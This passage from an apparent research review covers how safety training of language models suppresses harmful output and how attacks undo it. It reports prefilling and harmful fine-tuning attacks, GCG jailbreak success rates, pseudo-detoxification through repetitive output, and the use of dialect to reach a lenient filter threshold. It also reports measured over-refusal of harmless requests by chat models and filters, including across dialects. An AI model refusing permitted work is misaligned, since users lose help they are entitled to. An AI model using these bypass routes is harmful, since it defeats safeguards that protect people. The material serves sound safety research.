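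Yang and colleagues infer that DPO has "merely thinly masked" the harmful abilities, so that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could release them. They did not test this by disturbing a trained model. A change spread over thousands of neurons could instead be harder to cancel than a change in a few. The seven-neuron edit is consistent with both views, because it overpowered DPO's shift without undoing it.

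### How training changes reliance on the prompt

An attacker who controls only the prompt needs particular words in it to strongly influence the reply. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, measured this influence in two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on counter-narratives, replies that argue against hateful statements. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, with a hate-speech classifier supplying the reward.

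Both methods made the models somewhat less toxic. On 5,549 toxic prompts, RedPajama's share of toxic completions fell from 13% to 9% with fine-tuning and to 10% with reinforcement learning. (The paper prints these values as 0.13, 0.09 and 0.10 under a percent sign, but presumably means fractions.)

Scalena and colleagues then used gradients to estimate what share aᵢ of the influence on each new word came from prompt token i, and computed the entropy

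H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ

which is high when many tokens matter and low when a few dominate. Four tokens with equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.59. Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly over the prompt. Reinforcement learning left the distribution much as it was, although it reduced toxicity almost as well.

Two models can have similar toxicity scores and still process a hostile prompt differently. A model that relies less on single words might be harder to attack with a short trigger, but Scalena and colleagues ran no attacks. They also changed the training data and method together. Training on counter-narratives, which respond to a whole statement, could by itself teach a model to use more of the prompt.

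### Safety training in the first few tokens

In chat models, much of the suppression occurs at the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model has no safety training, but when they began its answers with the opening of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore appear safe even if training changes only the first few words of its answers.

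To test whether developers' training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Suppose the base model gives the opening of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the rest, once it has begun, a probability of 0.1. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But if an attacker can supply the opening, the model still has a 10% chance of producing the rest.

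The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses at the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when they supplied its first five tokens, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most for the early tokens. Such a quick reversal suggests that the model had kept the ability to produce harmful answers, since 100 examples are far too few to teach it from nothing.

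As a remedy, they trained the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was empty in half the cases and 1 to 100 tokens long in the rest. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with its own earlier answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
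|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a general test of helpfulness, the share of answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model fell only slightly after training, from 51.8% to 49.5%. In relative terms, the improvement was smallest against GCG, which still succeeded nearly one time in five. GCG usually optimises only for an agreeable opening, which is less effective once a model can recover from one. An attacker who adapted to the remedy would optimise for a longer stretch of the answer, so the GCG rates after training may understate how often such an attack would succeed.

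Recovery training did not stop harmful fine-tuning. For companies that let customers fine-tune a model, Qi and colleagues propose a different loss that protects the early tokens. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

wₜ = 2s(−βₜ rₜ)

where rₜ is the log of the factor by which fine-tuning has raised the token's probability. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves away from its original behaviour. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become e (about 2.7) times as likely, the weight is 0.24 at β = 2 but still 0.95 at β = 0.1, so later tokens can go on changing. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. The protection depends on the company running the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary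 loss.

Later work has found signs that safety training can affect more than the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal vectors at that marker clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. A model may therefore represent its answer as harmful while still writing it. A defence could use that signal, although an adaptive attacker might learn to disguise it.

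### Editing the weights that produce harmful text

If DPO leaves the toxic weights alone, an alternative is to change them directly. Knowledge editing alters a model's weights to change its response to a specific input. One method, DINM, compares the internal vectors for safe and unsafe text to locate where the harmful behaviour arises, then modifies the weights there. Dong, Tang and colleagues tested DINM on six models with seven or eight billion parameters in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026). They also tested FT-M, which fine-tunes on safe answers without looking for a toxic region.

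At a high learning rate, DINM nearly eliminated unsafe answers to 50 jailbreak prompts. But three of the six models produced almost nothing except one repeated word or phrase, which a safety classifier labels harmless. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Lower learning rates and fewer editing steps reduced the repetition but left more unsafe answers.

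A likely reason is that the weights that produce harmful text also help produce ordinary text, so an edit strong enough to disable the harmful behaviour damages ordinary writing too. The study did not examine the edited weights to check this. Its repetition detector catches only extreme cases, and other kinds of meaningless output may have counted as success.

Edits for different behaviours interfered with each other. Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in a row to each model and retested all ten prompts after each edit. Failures (unsafe or repetitive answers) fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. Three models became much more repetitive, Ministral-8B gave more unsafe answers than before, and Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the test used only ten prompts and one order of edits, but a service would need to cover far more than ten behaviours.

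Results in other languages depended on the model and the method. DINM worked consistently across nine languages only on Qwen2-7B, and on other models it did especially badly in Bengali and Hindi. Dong and colleagues conclude that edits made in English with FT-M hardly carry over to other languages, but their human-checked results for Qwen2-7B suggest otherwise. Of 100 Chinese prompts, 90 drew unsafe answers before editing, 82 after editing in Chinese and only 41 after editing in English. FT-M also made this model repetitive, which may account for some of the apparent benefit.

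An attacker could easily exploit these gaps, because translating a request or asking for something that no edit covered takes no optimisation. The study used fixed attack prompts, so an adaptive attack might defeat even the edits that held up.

### Leaving toxic text out of the training data

Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning a behaviour, so that there is nothing to suppress later. This works fairly well for factual knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained without text on biological threats, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

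Toxicity has proved harder to remove by filtering training data. In 2021, the DeepMind model trained with the strictest filter still had a toxicity probability of 0.41 on toxic prompts. *Deep Ignorance* also compared two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show the model several harmful exchanges before making a request. Both models resisted GCG, but the search ran for only five iterations.

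The two chat models came from *Safety Pretraining*, which reports a much better result from combining filtering with other changes to the training data. Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain their context and dangers, turned others into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added warning tags to unsafe passages. Most of these changes teach a model about harmful text instead of hiding it, so the improvement is not evidence that training removes toxic behaviour.

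Li and colleagues go further and argue that some toxic training text makes toxicity easier to control. They started from the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where the v are vectors of length 1 and j runs over all other concepts. If toxicity overlaps strongly with something harmless, steering away from one also disturbs the other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others.

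The same seemed to happen in Olmo-1B. Classifiers that detected toxicity from its attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when a fifth or more of the training text came from 4chan. The average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the heads where classifiers are most accurate.

The benefit is much clearer on ToxiGen, which contains both harmless and toxic prompts, than on RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, at similar perplexities.

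| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |

With DPO, the score on RealToxicityPrompts was worse with 20% toxic data (16.0) than with 10% (13.0). Ordinary fine-tuning benefited much less from toxic data than DPO did, with its score falling from 28.0 without toxic data to 25.8 with 10%.

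These results favour reliable suppression over incomplete removal, at least for toxicity on ordinary test prompts. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because Li and colleagues ran GCG against the steered models but not against those trained with DPO, where the toxic data had helped most on RealToxicityPrompts. They also did not try to reverse the steering or fine-tune the models back towards abuse. A clearer internal direction for toxicity could make either easier for someone with access to the weights.

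Developers can combine data filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers filtered sexual and other unwanted content from the pretraining data and then trained the model further for safety.

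## Rejection of harmless text by refusal-trained models and safety filters

The detoxification methods of 2021 made GPT-2 worse at handling harmless text that was written in African-American English (AAE) or mentioned identity groups. A chat model can fail the same users more visibly, by refusing to answer. Newer models rarely refuse the obviously harmless questions that earlier models refused, but they still refuse many borderline ones, and separate safety filters block others before the model can answer. It is largely unknown whether AAE speakers encounter more of these errors, because the main tests of refusal do not vary the dialect.

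### How researchers measure over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure it together with the opposite failure:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

A model that refuses everything has a perfect score on the second measure and the worst possible score on the first.

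The early test *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Some of the safe prompts use words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A Llama 2 model refused to answer that question on the grounds that it could not advise on harming living beings. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to certain words regardless of the request. OR-Bench generated its prompts automatically, so it could include about 80,000 harmless ones.

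Al Hasan and Biswas ran both tests on 21 open-weight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Their XSTest rates are probably too low. The rates are all multiples of 1/450, so the researchers apparently divided by all 450 prompts, safe and unsafe. Dividing by the 250 safe prompts would raise Llama-2-7B's over-refusal rate from 9.8% to 17.6%, and Llama-3-8B's from 4.2% to 7.6%.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026. Some of these models now have successors. Each model answered every prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one. The table also includes the hardest part of OR-Bench and a newer set, FalseReject.

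| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

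XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models. The high rejection rates on the other two sets are harder to interpret because each set's creators decided which prompts to label "harmless", and some are debatable. In one borderline *OR-Bench* prompt, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Sensitivity to single words no longer seems to explain most of the refusals. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request to explain the same topic. The refusals stopped in 263 cases. The models were apparently responding to what the user would receive as well as to the subject.

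The two rows for Opus 5 differ because Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused about three quarters of the failures. A test of only the model's written replies would have missed those failures.

Older methods of counting refusals are also unreliable. Searching for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, while the judges put it at 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses in more conversational language, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

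### Harmless mentions of identity groups

Jordan gives no breakdown by dialect or identity group. Al Hasan and Biswas provide one for their older models, using about 125,000 harmless statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text about minority groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused to respond to 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but to 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one example, Llama-3-8B responded to a statement by someone proud to be Jewish by declining to say anything that might be discriminatory.

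The gap between groups could come partly from the statements themselves. They differ in content as well as in the group they name, and a machine-written statement labeled "harmless" may still be unpleasant.

Newer Llama models refused harmless text much less often than older ones of similar size. On BOLD, a set of 7,201 text openings from Wikipedia about races, genders, religions, professions and political ideologies, Llama-2-7B refused 8.9%, Llama-3-8B 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.5%. This decline conflicts with Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that refusal behaviour is stable within a model family.

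They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their results by group hardly support this. Airavata, a small model made for India, produced harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. None of the other models had a clearly higher rate for mental disability than for other groups.

Services that screen online posts have related problems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services block too much group-related language in some cases and too little in others. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use themselves. Members of a community disagree about such words, and automated moderation does not capture their disagreement, so a filter with one fixed rule is bound to be wrong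 for some of them.

### Dialect in reward models

The reward models used to train chat models could pass on the dialect bias of the people who label their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

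*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score. The paper repeated the test with every text converted to African American English (AAE), using translation rules that AAE speakers had checked. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

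The errors included both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in White-Aligned English (WAE) but preferred an answer that gave away the PIN in AAE. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a supportive answer in WAE but a refusal in AAE. The paper does not report how often each error occurred, so it does not show whether dialect increases over-refusal.

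Part of the gap may come from the translations. All 17 models scored WAE answers higher than AAE ones on the translated texts, but on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored WAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts, so neither test settles the question.

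All 17 models also scored WAE answers higher than AAE answers when the prompt was in AAE. Training a chat model on these scores would discourage it from replying to AAE speakers in AAE, but some users would not object to that. *Rejected Dialects* cites a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

A later test is also evidence against a uniform penalty. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning problems written in each dialect, paired with the same correct answers. Eight of the ten models significantly preferred one dialect on average, but the effects were small and varied by task. On average, the models scored answers higher when algorithm problems were in WAE and when logic and planning problems were in AAE. Because the answers were fixed, the test could not detect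 the loss of accuracy that the 2025 study found.

Alignment training may also hide prejudice without removing it. Yang cites *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that preference-trained models can show covert but not open prejudice against African American English (AAE). A model could thus respond well to harmless text that mentions Black people and still treat AAE speakers worse, which tests based on identity mentions would not detect.

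### What a lower blocking threshold costs

A safety filter typically gives each message a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They are based on assumed score distributions, all normal with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for harmless WAE messages, 0.5 for harmless AAE messages and 3.5 for attacks.

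| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless WAE blocked, per 10,000 | Harmless AAE blocked, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% | 62 | 228 |
| 2.0 | 93% | 228 | 668 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 668 | 1,587 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 1,587 | 3,085 |

Each step down catches fewer new attacks than the one before and wrongly blocks more new harmless messages. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 catches 9 more attacks per 100, while going from 1.5 to 1.0 catches fewer than 2 more per 100 and wrongly blocks another 919 WAE and 1,498 AAE messages.

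A small difference in average score is enough to make the error rates very unequal. At a threshold of 2.0, the filter blocks harmless AAE messages 2.9 times as often as harmless WAE messages, a gap of 440 messages per 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 reduces the ratio to 1.9 but widens the gap to 1,498 per 10,000. The same change can therefore look like an improvement if a report gives only the ratio, or like a harm if it gives only the difference.

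A better classifier misses fewer attacks and blocks fewer harmless messages. If attacks scored 4.5 on average instead of 3.5, a threshold of 3.0 would catch 93% of them and block only about 13 of every 10,000 harmless WAE messages and 62 of every 10,000 harmless AAE messages. Both groups would have fewer harmless messages blocked, but AAE speakers would be 4.6 times as likely as WAE speakers to have one blocked, up from 2.9 times.

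The operator could instead set a threshold 0.5 higher for text in African American English (AAE), which would equalise wrongful blocks. But if writing an attack in AAE did not raise its score, attackers could use the dialect to get the more lenient threshold.

Comparing different models can obscure this trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench and concluded that the two are independent. That result depends heavily on Airavata, which refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, their published rates give a correlation of about −0.38, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance. Some models did well on both measures. Qwen-2.5-72B,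 for example, refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts and complied with none of the harmful ones.

### Signs that the trade-off has eased

OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving a refusal threshold alone cannot improve both measures.

Over-refusal by Anthropic's models varies by subject. In its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found very low over-refusal in the areas covered by its usage policy. But Fable 5's filters diverted requests to an older model, and outside testers often triggered them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had about 8% of its tasks diverted, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity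 questions.

Anthropic updated the biology filter in August. *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reported that the update reduced diversions of biology questions by 85% in the company's own tests. The article does not report whether the filter still catches as many dangerous requests. In the illustrative table, simply raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 would cut wrongful blocks by 86% for AAE and 91% for WAE, but would let through about seven times as many attacks.

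Anthropic reports that the filters for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those for Fable 5 did at launch. It also chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and expects the filters to keep blocking some harmless uses. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

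Jailbreak defences differ widely in how often they make models refuse harmless prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The undefended model refused 12.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. RPO, which Nasr and colleagues had broken on other models in 2025, raised this by 16 percentage points, although it refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and coding. RPO may therefore block many harmless prompts while giving little protection against a determined attacker. A newer defence, ReFuse, which combines a score based on the prompt with one based on the early stages of the response, raised refusals by only 3 points.

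None of these figures are broken down by users' dialect or identity group, so the improvements could have benefited some groups much more than others. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *RefusalBench* (2026), which contains 47 sets of three biology requests that share a task and differ only in how dangerous the biological target is. Keeping a request's meaning constant and varying only its dialect would give separate over-refusal rates for AAE and WAE.
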